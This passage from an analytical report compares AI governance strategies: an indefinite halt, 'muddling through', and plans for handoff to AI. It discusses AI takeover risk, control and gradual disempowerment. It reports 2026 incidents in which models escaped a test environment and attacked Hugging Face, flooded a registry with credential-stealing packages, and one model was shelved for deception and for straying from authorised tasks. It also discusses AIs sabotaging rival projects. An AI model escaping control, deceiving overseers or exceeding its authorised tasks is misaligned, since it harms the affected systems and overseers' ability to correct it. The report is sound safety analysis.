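The main objection to a halt is that it wouldn't last and that its collapse would be worse than having no agreement. Plan A says that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly turn into another dangerous race within a decade or so. By then, there might be more chips and worse relations between the great powers, and human researchers would have worked on alignment without the help that AIs might have given them under Plan A.

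A halt may also become harder to defend the longer it works. Plan A gives both countries a growing AI economy that they would lose if the deal failed. Under a halt, they would have to keep giving up such an economy to avoid a disaster nobody has seen, and leaders who take office later may fear it less.

Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement might fail if a member runs a secret project or a country outside the treaty builds advanced AI. World leaders might then have to either risk a secret project succeeding or abandon the treaty and take the risk of building superintelligence themselves. But the team is optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough to stop a country that broke them, even while today's chips still exist. They also argue that delay would make a halt harder, because chips will spread and governments may build secret facilities.

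Their best answer is that a pause of about five years might still reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, so a halt could be worth attempting even if it didn't last for decades. The race could still be worse afterwards, depending on what people build during the pause. If factories keep producing better chips, it could restart much faster than before. If governments restrict algorithmic research and shrink the chip supply, countries would resume from about the same point or further back, with some extra years of alignment research. The claim that collapse would be worse than no agreement is therefore much stronger against Plan S as published than against a halt that also dismantles chip factories.

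Decades of enforcement would also be politically dangerous. Governments that can monitor researchers and computers could use that power against their critics. To reduce this danger, Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers, shared international control and more transparency. They also argue that the present race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a good reason to prefer a halt over the race, but not over a slowdown, because a slowdown also tries to spread power and needs its inspections for less time.

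Even a stable halt leaves open what should come next. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists "not a complete strategy" among a halt's drawbacks, and mostly defers the question of how people should resume development.

### The completed list

1. Alignment: existing models must be safe enough to keep using. Researchers must solve alignment before the halt ends, mostly without help from more capable AI.

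2. Time: the halt should begin before AI automates AI research and may have to last for decades. It must last longer still if it depends on human intelligence enhancement. No country needs a lead.

3. Access: people can keep using existing AI, but governments must restrict research that could make superintelligence cheaper to build. They should also shrink the chip supply, or at least stop it from growing.

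4. Coordination: the United States and China must sign, account for their chips and accept inspections. Almost every other country able to build advanced AI must join or be unable to continue alone.

5. Defence: the world needs protection against misuse of existing models, and the coalition must be able to stop a project that breaks the rules without starting a major war.

6. Aftermath: governments must keep enforcing the halt after the original fear fades, without using it to suppress their critics. They need conditions for ending it safely and must leave as little as possible for a new race to use if it fails.

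## Muddling through: no designed end state, only repeated repair

Unlike supporters of a halt, who still have to decide what should follow it, supporters of muddling through don't choose an end state. They expect companies, courts, regulators and researchers to deal with the dangers of AI one at a time, as people have done with cars, aircraft and the internet.

The classic defence of this way of working is *The science of "muddling" through* (1959), by the American political scientist Charles Lindblom. He imagined an official who has to do something about inflation. The official could try to list every value at stake, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, work out how much of one is worth how much of another, and compare every possible policy, including the abolition of markets. Nobody could finish that calculation, but an official who tries to keep prices level and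 ignores most other values for the moment can at least begin.

Lindblom called the exhaustive approach the "root" method and the limited one the "branch" method. According to the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a set of notes on his article, people using the root method usually settle their goals before they study policies, while people using the branch method choose goals and policies together. Backchaining is closer to the root method because it starts from a goal.

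### Why Lindblom preferred small steps

Lindblom thought nobody understood society well enough to avoid repeated mistakes. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally* (2020), he gives four reasons why a series of small changes avoids "serious lasting mistakes". Past steps show what similar steps will probably do. Policymakers don't have to predict the effects of a big jump. Each new step tests their last prediction, and they can often correct a mistake fairly quickly. Acquisition Talk, a blog about American military purchasing, uses his argument to oppose forecasting a weapon's whole lifetime cost before development begins.

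Jonathan Bendor's *Incrementalism* (2015) reports that the method has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, but its main rules of thumb are widely used in many fields.

AI could undermine all four reasons. Experience with one model is a poor guide to the next if the two behave differently. A release that looks like a small step may turn out to be a large one. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

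### What is left to work back from

Without an end state, the chain of requirements has to start from people's continuing ability to notice and correct errors. To correct an error, somebody must have both the authority to order a repair and the knowledge to choose the right one. That person must first hear about the error, and before that, the error must appear in a form that people survive.

Financial regulators had all of this in 2010, when share prices suddenly collapsed in the "Flash Crash". Automated trading probably contributed, and regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this example to show how governments can regulate dangerous uses of AI as they arise.

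The last requirement is the hardest to secure, because it depends partly on luck. If the first clear sign of a misaligned AI is a successful takeover, it will be too late to install safeguards.

### Ordinary effort against very powerful AI

Some people who expect AI to become extremely powerful still think muddling through could work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues this in *Success without dignity* (2023). He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries.

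He divides the task into two problems. One is making the first roughly human-level AIs safe. This might be easy, because a model that has learned from huge amounts of human writing may already have the ordinary idea of doing what its supervisor wants, and a little more training could get it to act on that idea. Developers could also train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AIs are dangerous, and have people check a random sample of the arguments.

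The other problem is stopping others from deploying a dangerous AI. Karnofsky imagines several ways to solve it. Researchers might find a cheap alignment method that everyone adopts. A convincing demonstration of danger might persuade governments to enforce standards. Or AIs might become so good at fixing security flaws that people could contain even very capable systems. In each case, aligned AIs would greatly outnumber misaligned ones.

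One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope has weakened since 2023. The best models at that time learned mostly by predicting text and very little from rewards for good results, so they had few chances to learn that deceiving a supervisor can earn rewards. He guessed that developers would rely more on rewards over time, and they have.

He also answers three objections: that AI could outgrow its supervisors too quickly, that human-level ability may come with dangerous goals, and that misaligned AIs could cause a catastrophe even when outnumbered. He thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right. But if each independently had a 40% chance of being right, the chance that all three were wrong would be only 22%. That is far from safe, though it fits his estimate of "above 10%".

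Karnofsky agrees that it isn't safe. He expects society to handle AI badly, with weak rules and reckless people even at the best companies, and compares the result to a bed net full of holes, which may still prevent malaria. He therefore prefers a playbook to a plan. A plan fails unless several things go right, while each play in a playbook improves the odds a little even if people neglect the others. He recommends four:

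- Alignment research. Modest progress could be enough if the first human-level AIs are fairly easy to align.
- Standards and monitoring. Even a vague voluntary standard could make it costly for a company to release a model that it can't show to be safe.
- A successful but careful AI company. It could pay for safety research and develop practices that others copy.
- Information security. Thieves who need months to steal a model give everyone else those months to prepare.

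Karnofsky regards the third play as the riskiest, because a company can always say that it must race now in order to do good later. He also discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic. The plays depend on one another. For example, if thieves copy the careful company's weights, that company's success has helped a careless rival.

### A requirement list from inside a company

Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) is the most detailed list of requirements for muddling through. Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, sets out what Anthropic or a similar company would need to achieve, without committing Anthropic to any of it. He assumes that if AI able to replace any remote worker, including AI researchers, is possible, it will probably arrive this decade, while politics and business culture are much as they are today.

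Before then, the company must stay close to the frontier of AI, since it can't study the most advanced systems without having them. It must align its models well enough to get useful research out of them, and surround them with safeguards that would hold even if the models tried to do serious harm. It must protect the weights against all attacks except the most sophisticated ones by governments. It also needs tests that detect dangerous abilities early and evidence that would convince outsiders, and it must prepare for a pause that might threaten its survival. Bowman accepts some risk of misalignment at this stage, because people would probably catch bad behaviour before it became a global catastrophe.

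He suggests a useful test for a company's safety rules, which he calls the "LeCun Test". Suppose a rival adopts the same rules and puts someone in charge of them who thinks the dangers of advanced AI are mostly nonsense. The rules are good enough if the rival still behaves safely, or at least fails where everyone can see it. Any plan that relies on ordinary institutions needs rules that pass this test, because many of the people who apply the rules won't share the fears of the people who wrote them.

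Once AI can do most research, Bowman wants it to do much of the safety work. By the time AI is far more capable than people, the company must have completely solved alignment, or something almost as hard that rules out a catastrophic loss of control. He lists nothing for the period after that, because mistakes would be very hard to recover from and the company would probably have already made its most important decisions.

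*The Checklist* therefore describes muddling through with a deadline. Lindblom's official never expects a final answer, but Bowman's company needs one before its AI becomes too capable for the company to correct mistakes. Researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2025 that a good enough understanding of alignment was unlikely to arrive in time, and that people were even less likely to know if they had it. If they are right, the company must be ready to stop at the deadline and its rivals must stop too, which would require much of the treaty that this success story was supposed to do without.

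### If change takes decades

Narayanan and Kapoor see no such deadline. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and think the idea of superintelligence, as usually described, is incoherent. They distinguish new methods from the products that use them and from the adoption of those products. Electricity had little effect on productivity until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way their staff worked. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of all work hours.

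Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help identify cases the doctor has missed. Failures like this make hospitals cautious about adopting new tools, which gives regulators more time.

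Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for the very fast progress in AI methods since 2024. It depends on their claim that the risks come mainly from using AI rather than from developing it. In a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they accept that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI.

An incident two months later fits their view less easily. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents were involved, and 700 of them took part in the attack. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, so slow adoption did not protect anyone.

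For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means limiting the damage from shocks that nobody could predict. Some of their measures should help whatever AI turns out to be. These include a free press, technical experts in government, early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Other measures, such as releasing open models, would spread power more widely but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would adopt these cautiously and be ready to change course.

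Releasing open models is a poor choice by Lindblom's standard, because no one can recall the weights if the policy later changes. Keeping models secret has a similar weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a society that relies on secrecy has little else to protect it when a model leaks.

### Hearing about errors in time

The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of serious, visible and survivable warning that muddling through requires. OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the public and to the European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for advanced models. But LawAI, an organisation that researches AI and law, doubts that the wording of the law clearly required a report.

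The law covers incidents that lead to death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for finished AI products and never adapted it to general-purpose models, even though they added rules for those models after ChatGPT appeared. The European Commission now counts serious cybersecurity breaches as well, though its reading doesn't bind the courts. An incident involving only unreleased models might still go unreported.

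In another incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded a Ruby software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. OpenAI did not report this incident.

California's law sets an even higher bar for reporting. The theft of a leading model's weights must be reported only if it causes death or injury, and another category requires 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. LawAI wants companies to report near misses and events that anyone can recognise, such as a model's escape from its controls, even if no harm results. It also wants the state to have the power to demand records and examine the systems involved. For Europe, it suggests protecting companies from penalties when they report incidents, as aviation authorities do.

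A simple model shows how much near misses matter. Suppose a flaw keeps reappearing until somebody fixes it. Each time, it has a probability *c* of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise it causes a near miss, which leads to a repair with probability *f*. The chance that the flaw eventually causes a catastrophe is

*c* / (*c* + *f* − *cf*).

If 10% of failures are disasters (*c*) and the rest are near misses, the chance that a disaster comes before the first repair depends on *f*, the share of near misses that lead to a repair. That chance is 10% if every near miss leads to a repair, 18% if half do, and 53% if only one in ten does. A law that applies only after 50 deaths makes *f* close to zero.

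### Audits, regulators and liability

Repairs also need people outside the company who can insist on them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan judged society's preparation for catastrophic AI risks to be "on track". But in their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming and note that it had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which people with very different views of AI support.

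Some action followed in September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. At the launch, the vice president praised the government's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Each company must now set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, but there is no penalty if it doesn't, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026).

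Control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), so auditors may start work before they have a common standard to check against. The companies they judge will also pay their fees. Bowman hoped for auditing organisations so widely trusted that avoiding all of them would look suspicious, but the accord doesn't yet provide any.

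Karnofsky's playbook suggests a more hopeful reading, in which companies accept weak rules, a profession of auditors and testers grows up around them, and a government that later decides to regulate hires those people and makes the rules binding. This can take a long time, and LawAI warns that a government will need years to build the capacity to oversee transformative AI. The process also works better when the rules are public, because researchers can then point out mistakes in them. In August 2026, the American government and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for official reviews of new models but kept it confidential, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it.

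OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a company will act on a warning. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI changed course after a bad test result, which *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* doubted a company would really do.

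But the episode also shows that a newer model can be less well aligned than developers require, and muddling through will fail if there are many such reversals once models become dangerous. OpenAI based the decision on its own tests and judgement, and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If a developer retrains a deceptive model until it passes the tests, outsiders need to know whether the training removed the deception or taught the model to hide it.

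Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, a report by The Next Web, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so an alert might not reach the developers most likely to repeat the mistake behind it.

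Legal liability, which Buterin also proposed, works without anyone having to predict the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that courts may struggle to establish what caused the harm, and that the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful work. Liability also stops working for the largest disasters, because a company worth $1 trillion loses no more from causing $10 trillion of damage than from causing $1 trillion. It is most useful for the small and medium-sized harms that people are supposed to learn from.

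### How fast the risk must fall

The main objection to muddling through is that even a small yearly risk of catastrophe accumulates. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving five centuries is below 1%.

The answer is very different if the risk keeps falling. Suppose it is 1% a year for the first decade, 0.5% for the second, and goes on halving every ten years. However long people wait, the yearly risks never add up to more than

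10 × (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …) = 20%,

and the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is about 82%. People could then reach existential security without ever choosing an end state.

The result depends on where the risk starts and how quickly it falls. If it starts at 5% a year and halves every decade, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 36%, almost the same as for a century at a constant 1%. If it starts at 1% but takes 30 years to halve, the chance is 55%. A risk that keeps falling can still make catastrophe certain if it falls too slowly. Suppose it is 1% for 10 years, 0.5% for the next 20, 0.25% for the next 40, and so on. Each period then carries a total risk of nearly 10%, and there is no limit to the number of periods.

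Nobody knows the real yearly risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. But muddling through requires the risk to fall, whatever its starting level, and more capable AI raises it. Suppose that, without repairs, new abilities would double the yearly risk every two years. The risk would then rise 32-fold in a decade, and repairs would have to cut it 64-fold to bring it to half its starting level. This is much easier to imagine in Narayanan and Kapoor's world, where change takes decades, than in Bowman's, where AI may go from human-level to far beyond it in months or a few years.

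### Losing control one improvement at a time

Muddling through could fail even if the risk of sudden catastrophe keeps falling. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future through a series of changes that each look reasonable. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that reason weakens. A company that replaces its staff with AI can undercut one that doesn't. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less need for healthy, educated citizens and less to fear from a strike.

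These changes can reinforce one another. Companies that gain wealth from AI can use it to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the next change easier. This does not require an AI to deceive anyone or plan a takeover. The argument is a particular problem for Lindblom's method because there may be no accident to report, and people gradually lose the power to correct mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor take concentrated power and the decline of democracy very seriously, but they think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI, which would leave people and organisations in control. Competition makes this less certain, because if supervision slows a company down, its managers have a reason to supervise less each year.

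Another reply is that people don't need economic power to keep political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Citizens could use their votes now to secure a share of the wealth from AI and legal limits on what officials may hand over to AI. Aligned AI could help by warning each person which proposals would weaken their position. This reply is good while elections still decide who governs, but weaker over the long run. Governments now depend on workers, police officers and soldiers, who want pensioners treated well because they expect to grow old themselves, whereas a government served by AI would not depend on any of these people.

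The replies make disempowerment look avoidable if somebody is watching for it. Narayanan and Kapoor clarify their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) and accept that resilience must cover diffuse harms as well as disasters. Watching for disempowerment would require slower-moving measures alongside incident reports, such as workers' share of income, the share of tax revenue that comes from workers, and how often officials overrule an AI's advice. People would also have to agree in advance on what level should worry them, since each year's figure will look much like the last.

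### The completed list

1. Alignment: it must improve with each model, at least as fast as the models become more dangerous. Faults must show up while AI is still weak enough for people to correct it. If superintelligence comes, researchers must solve alignment first.

2. Time: people must repair each problem before a worse one arrives. Society as a whole doesn't need anyone to have a lead, though a careful company must stay near the frontier.

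3. Access: regulators, auditors and other developers must learn about incidents and near misses. Companies must protect dangerous weights, because nobody can undo a leak or an open release.

4. Coordination: the story needs no grand treaty at first, but the leading developers must accept outside audits, and governments must share warnings. Voluntary promises must become binding before they matter most.

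5. Defence: society must be able to survive the errors from which it learns. Governments need skilled regulators, and companies must face liability for the harm they cause.

6. Aftermath: there is no final state to protect. The yearly risk must keep falling fast enough, and people must keep the political and economic power to correct their institutions.

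## Where the five lists differ

Muddling through is the only one of the five stories without a final state to protect, but its supporters still have to answer the same six questions. The table below, which is original to this report, condenses the five completed lists. The people whose plans it summarises might word some entries differently.

| | Pivotal act | Defensive acceleration | Coordinated slowdown | Indefinite halt | Muddling through |
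|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment** | AI does one bounded but extremely powerful task safely at the first attempt | AI runs defences reliably; proofs and physical protection reduce the need for trust | Expert-level AIs do useful alignment research before people fully trust them | Existing models are safe to use; people solve the rest mostly without stronger AI | Alignment improves with each model; faults show while people can still correct them |
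| **Time** | A lead long enough to check the AI, plan the act and finish it | Protection arrives before attackers get each new ability | About ten years, starting before AI automates AI research | Probably decades, starting before AI automates AI research | Each repair comes before a worse problem does |
| **Access** | Weights, methods and probably the plan stay secret | Defenders get strong models first, many independent groups later | Companies publish research but keep weights secret; several have similar models | People keep existing AI; governments restrict research and the chip supply | Companies report near misses and guard dangerous weights |
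| **Coordination** | No agreement with rivals | No treaty at first; governments fund defences | The United States and China sign and accept inspections | The same, plus almost every other capable country | Developers accept audits; promises become binding in time |
| **Defence** | The project survives theft and attack until the act is complete | Protection covers every domain where one attack could be catastrophic | Data centres prevent theft and escape; the world guards against misuse | The world guards against misuse; the coalition stops violators without a major war | Society survives the errors it learns from |
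| **Aftermath** | Trustworthy operators keep rivals stopped and eventually give up power | People keep choosing defensive technology; nobody gains control over the rest | Aligned AI or other lasting protection replaces the deal | Enforcement outlasts the original fear; the halt can end safely | The yearly risk keeps falling; people can still correct their institutions |

### Reading across the rows

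Every end state requires some alignment, but for different tasks. The pivotal act is the hardest single test of alignment, because the AI has one attempt at a task that nobody can rehearse. A halt requires much less of AI but much more of human researchers, who may have to solve alignment without AI's help.

The row on time covers two different requirements. A pivotal act needs a lead over rivals, while a slowdown and a halt both need extra years for everybody. Supporters of defensive acceleration and muddling through don't assume either, so they face one short deadline after another.

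A pivotal act limits access to powerful AI to one project, while defensive acceleration eventually extends it to many people. Supporters of a slowdown and a halt also disagree about publishing research. Coordination ranges from no agreement with rivals to a treaty that covers nearly every country able to build advanced AI. The last two rows change mainly in who needs protection and whom the world has to trust. The world has to trust a handful of operators after a pivotal act, while under defensive acceleration it depends on the choices of whole populations for generations.

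Each of the five lists has at least one requirement that is hard to meet. A project that attempts a pivotal act doesn't have to negotiate with its rivals, but it needs a long lead over them and exceptionally well-aligned AI. Supporters of a halt don't have to trust very capable AI, but they need nearly worldwide agreement that lasts for decades.

Some columns are also much more alike than others. The slowdown and the halt share most of their entries on chips and inspections. Defensive acceleration and muddling through are close enough that *Analysis of global AI governance strategies* (Martin and colleagues, 2024) puts Buterin's essay, Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* and Anthropic's *The Checklist* under one strategy, "cooperative development". Under this strategy, regulation helps trustworthy developers stay ahead, and many aligned systems protect people against dangerous ones. *AI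 Governance to Avoid Extinction* also discusses defensive acceleration as a possible remedy in its "Light-Touch" scenario, where governments interfere little with AI companies. MIRI's team rates the risks of both misuse and loss of control as high in that scenario, and doubts the remedy because biological weapons look easier to make than to defend against.

Defensive acceleration requires protection before the first catastrophic attack, while muddling through depends on learning from smaller failures. A country might be good at one and bad at the other, so combining the two columns would hide an important difference.

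Each entry also simplifies a dispute among people who favour the same story. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one participant, like Tom Davidson, preferred limiting chips to limiting algorithms, and thought this alone could often gain 15–30 years, compared with about ten under Plan A. A reader of the group's announcement doubted that private companies would still own the most advanced AI under a deal with China. The reader argued that if American leaders feared superintelligence enough to sign, they would probably take over the companies too. The slowdown would then have one of the main features of a national project, and "several companies have similar models" might no longer describe the United States.

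### Wei Dai's table of 2019

The first comparison of this kind seems to be a table that Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, drew up in 2019. Dai had noticed that researchers who all wanted to build "safe" AI often had different outcomes in mind. The table has five columns:

- Sovereign singleton: an autonomous superintelligence takes over the world and runs it according to human values.
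- Pivotal tool: people use a limited AI for a pivotal act, after which it waits for instructions.
- Corrigible contender: an AI follows its users' short-term wishes while competing with other AIs for resources and influence.
- Interim quality-of-life improver: governments hold back the most capable AI while people use safer, limited systems to cure diseases and solve other problems.
- Research assistant: a project uses AI to speed up its research and turn a small lead into a larger one.

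Dai compared the stories in a table with seven rows. Four cover how much the AI does without people, how difficult the safety problems are, how far the story relies on "human safety", and how large an advantage the AI needs over its competitors. The other three cover whether the story still works if safety measures make the AI less capable, whether it assumes strong global coordination, and whether only a few people have access to the AI.

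The pivotal tool and the interim quality-of-life improver both have low autonomy, tolerate a loss of capability and restrict access. But the pivotal tool needs a large advantage over competitors and no global coordination, while the improver needs strong coordination and no advantage. Dai also rated the improver lower on the difficulty of its safety problems (low rather than medium) and on its reliance on human safety (medium rather than high). In the newer table, the pivotal act similarly needs a lead, while the slowdown and the halt need an agreement.

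Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher whom Dai credited with the improver story, was less sure that coordination was needed. He thought strong coordination might be unnecessary if such an AI could keep up with less safe ones, but would be essential if powerful unaligned AI turned out to be very easy to build. So a "yes" in that cell depends on a technical fact that nobody knew. Several other entries in the table are also conditional. For example, defensive acceleration needs an international pause only if defences fall behind.

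The human safety row was the hardest to agree on. One commenter thought the pivotal tool should be rated low because competent, careful people would build the AI and use it to prevent the problems Dai feared. The commenter imagined them ordering it to give them the power to shut down unsafe AI projects with as little disruption as possible. Another participant answered that the story would still rely on those people just as much. For as long as they used the AI, they would face the moral hazard that Arbital describes. The AI might also present them with choices that human judgement had never had to handle, or with moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive, as Dai had warned in another post. The participant thought the commenter was estimating how likely these people were to fail, when the row was about how much the story relied on them not failing.

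The distinction is sound, but the label "human safety" was confusing. Another reader asked whether it meant philosophical competence or the absence of malicious people, and the commenter who had disputed the rating wasn't sure what it covered either. The entries in the five-column table show what a story depends on, not how likely people are to achieve it.

Dai's table has no row for protecting the rest of the world, and only the disputed row deals with the aftermath. But the table shows that a requirement can be central to one story and irrelevant to another.

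### When a requirement appears or disappears

A requirement can differ from one list to the next in four ways. It can be on one list but not the other, be larger or smaller, or be needed earlier or later. Something one story requires can also make another less likely to work.

An inventory of the world's AI chips is on only some of the lists, including those for a slowdown and a halt. *AI 2040* expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave the equivalent of about 3 million H100s unaccounted for. Those missing chips would matter more in a halt than in a slowdown, because in a halt there may be no legal project far ahead of a hidden one.

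Muddling through doesn't need the inventory at first, and defensive acceleration needs something similar only for a pause. A project planning a pivotal act doesn't need one before it acts either, but an AI ordered to burn all the GPUs would have to find them first. The AI would then be doing the work instead of inspectors, so a coordination problem would become part of the alignment problem.

### How much alignment the available time allows

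Every list includes alignment, but how much of it people can reasonably demand depends on the time available. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks situations by the political will to reduce the risk. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation, which leaves about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the American government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company has two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company has limited computing power and little support from the company's leaders. These letters match the plans in *AI 2040* only roughly. Greenblatt's Plan A resembles the coordinated slowdown, and Plan B resembles the national project.

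Suppose it takes six months to train a model, find out what is wrong with it and choose a better design. Plan A leaves time for 20 of these rounds, Plan B for two to six, and Plan C for one at most. The team in Plan D can't decide when a round begins or ends.

With ten years, researchers can abandon a promising design because they don't understand it well enough, or choose a safer one that needs much more computing power. It is also reasonable to require that people understand the alignment work well enough to rely on it for superintelligence, and that outsiders have time to check it.

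One to three years would give researchers time to correct some mistakes, but not to pursue every safer route. One such route is whole-brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into a computer so that people can think as fast as AIs. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises work by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, estimates with great uncertainty that this would take three to five years, even with powerful AIs and an enormous budget. It calls the project very hard in Plan B and almost hopeless in Plan C.

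With only months, people can't realistically demand a complete solution, so the roadmap for Plan C aims for a handoff, in which a company lets AIs build their successors, manage outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. By default, the company would stop making its AIs more capable once they were just able to do all this. It would then spend most of its lead making them trustworthy and leave the rest for the AIs to use after the handoff. Stopping earlier would be safer in some respects, but weaker AIs would speed up the safety work less.

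The AIs at the handoff need only be aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are better in all three ways. Greenblatt calls this a "basin of good deference". The starting point matters because changes compound over generations. In a simple model where each generation of AIs removes a tenth of the faults it inherits, about 12% of the original faults remain after 20 generations. If each generation instead adds a tenth, there are nearly seven times as many faults as at the start.

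In Plan D, a safety team can ask for even less. It may be unable to stop the company from training more dangerous models, so it has to get as much useful research as it can from the AIs and prepare for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. It might have to wait for more capable AIs before it can finish basic work, although waiting adds to the danger.

A shorter deadline limits what researchers can achieve without lowering the requirements for safety. If anything, AIs in Plan C need to be more trustworthy than AIs at the same stage in Plan A, because people will have less time to check their work and rivals will be close behind. After the handoff, these AIs must also keep other developers from building a misaligned superintelligence. If safe methods are easy to adopt, the AIs can give them away. Otherwise, they have to stay ahead of the other developers, get governments to regulate them,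 or sabotage their projects. Plan C can therefore end in a pivotal act or a treaty, with AIs doing much of the planning.

The *Distillation* describes AI takeover as arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, even though the plan assumes a responsible leader who will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk. Its source also predicts that real companies will do worse. They will probably make their AIs more capable too quickly, then gradually lose control as people become too slow to follow events, without ever deciding on a handoff.

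Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody works on the problem. The plans differ in time, resources, and how willing leaders are to act on bad news, so time alone can't explain the whole difference in risk.

### When to settle who holds power

All five lists include deciding who will control the most powerful AI, but the deadlines differ widely. A project planning a pivotal act must decide before it acts, because nobody could force its leaders to accept limits afterwards. Secrecy makes this harder, since the people with the most reason to demand limits may not know the project exists.

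Plan A leaves about 11 years between the deal in 2029 and superintelligence in 2040. Governments still need some rules on the first day, but they can learn from the early years before they let AIs make the most dangerous decisions. A halt can leave the question open for decades, as MIRI's proposal largely does. Under muddling through, there may never be one obvious date, so people have to protect their power to object before they notice they are losing it.

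The deadline also depends on how easily a government can switch plans. Martin and colleagues think countries that begin with cooperative development can later switch to a national race or a moratorium. A country that begins by racing would find it much harder to switch, because acting alone would damage the trust that an agreement needs. Moving from a moratorium to cooperative development might be feasible, though AI could then advance very quickly if chips had kept improving during the moratorium. Moving from a moratorium to a race for dominance seems infeasible to them.

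The government behind a national project must therefore consider a treaty before it starts, even if it expects to win. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists related research questions, including how such a project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous. Under a slowdown, regulators can ask that question before each increase in capability, but in a national project they have to ask it while a rival is catching up.

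### When an American lead helps and when it hurts

A national project needs a lead over other countries to carry out a pivotal act. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for a large American lead even without such an act. Anthropic wants the United States to tighten controls on chip exports and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of better American ones. It thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12–24 months, compared with at least several months in May 2026.

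Part of the argument is about democracy, since Anthropic fears that the Chinese government would use the best AI for repression and war. The rest is about safety. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models with less testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also thinks talks with China about AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

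Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy because it competes with the companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict. The point about testing is still a good one. A company with a one-year lead can spend six months on safety and stay ahead, which a company with a one-month lead can't do. But a lead improves safety only if somebody is willing to use the extra time for safety work. The leaders in Plan C are willing to slow down for several months, and even they are biased towards going ahead.

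The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examined how the value of such goals depends on the plan. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, describes nine visions of how the world might get through the arrival of powerful AI. According to BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a course reading guide, the visions differ in whether governments or private companies control AI and in whether development is centralised. Each vision is rated for feasibility and for the risks of AI takeover, war and concentrated power.

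Delaney and colleagues find that better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all nine visions. A larger American lead over China looks less valuable under visions that try to preserve an international balance of power, though not necessarily harmful.

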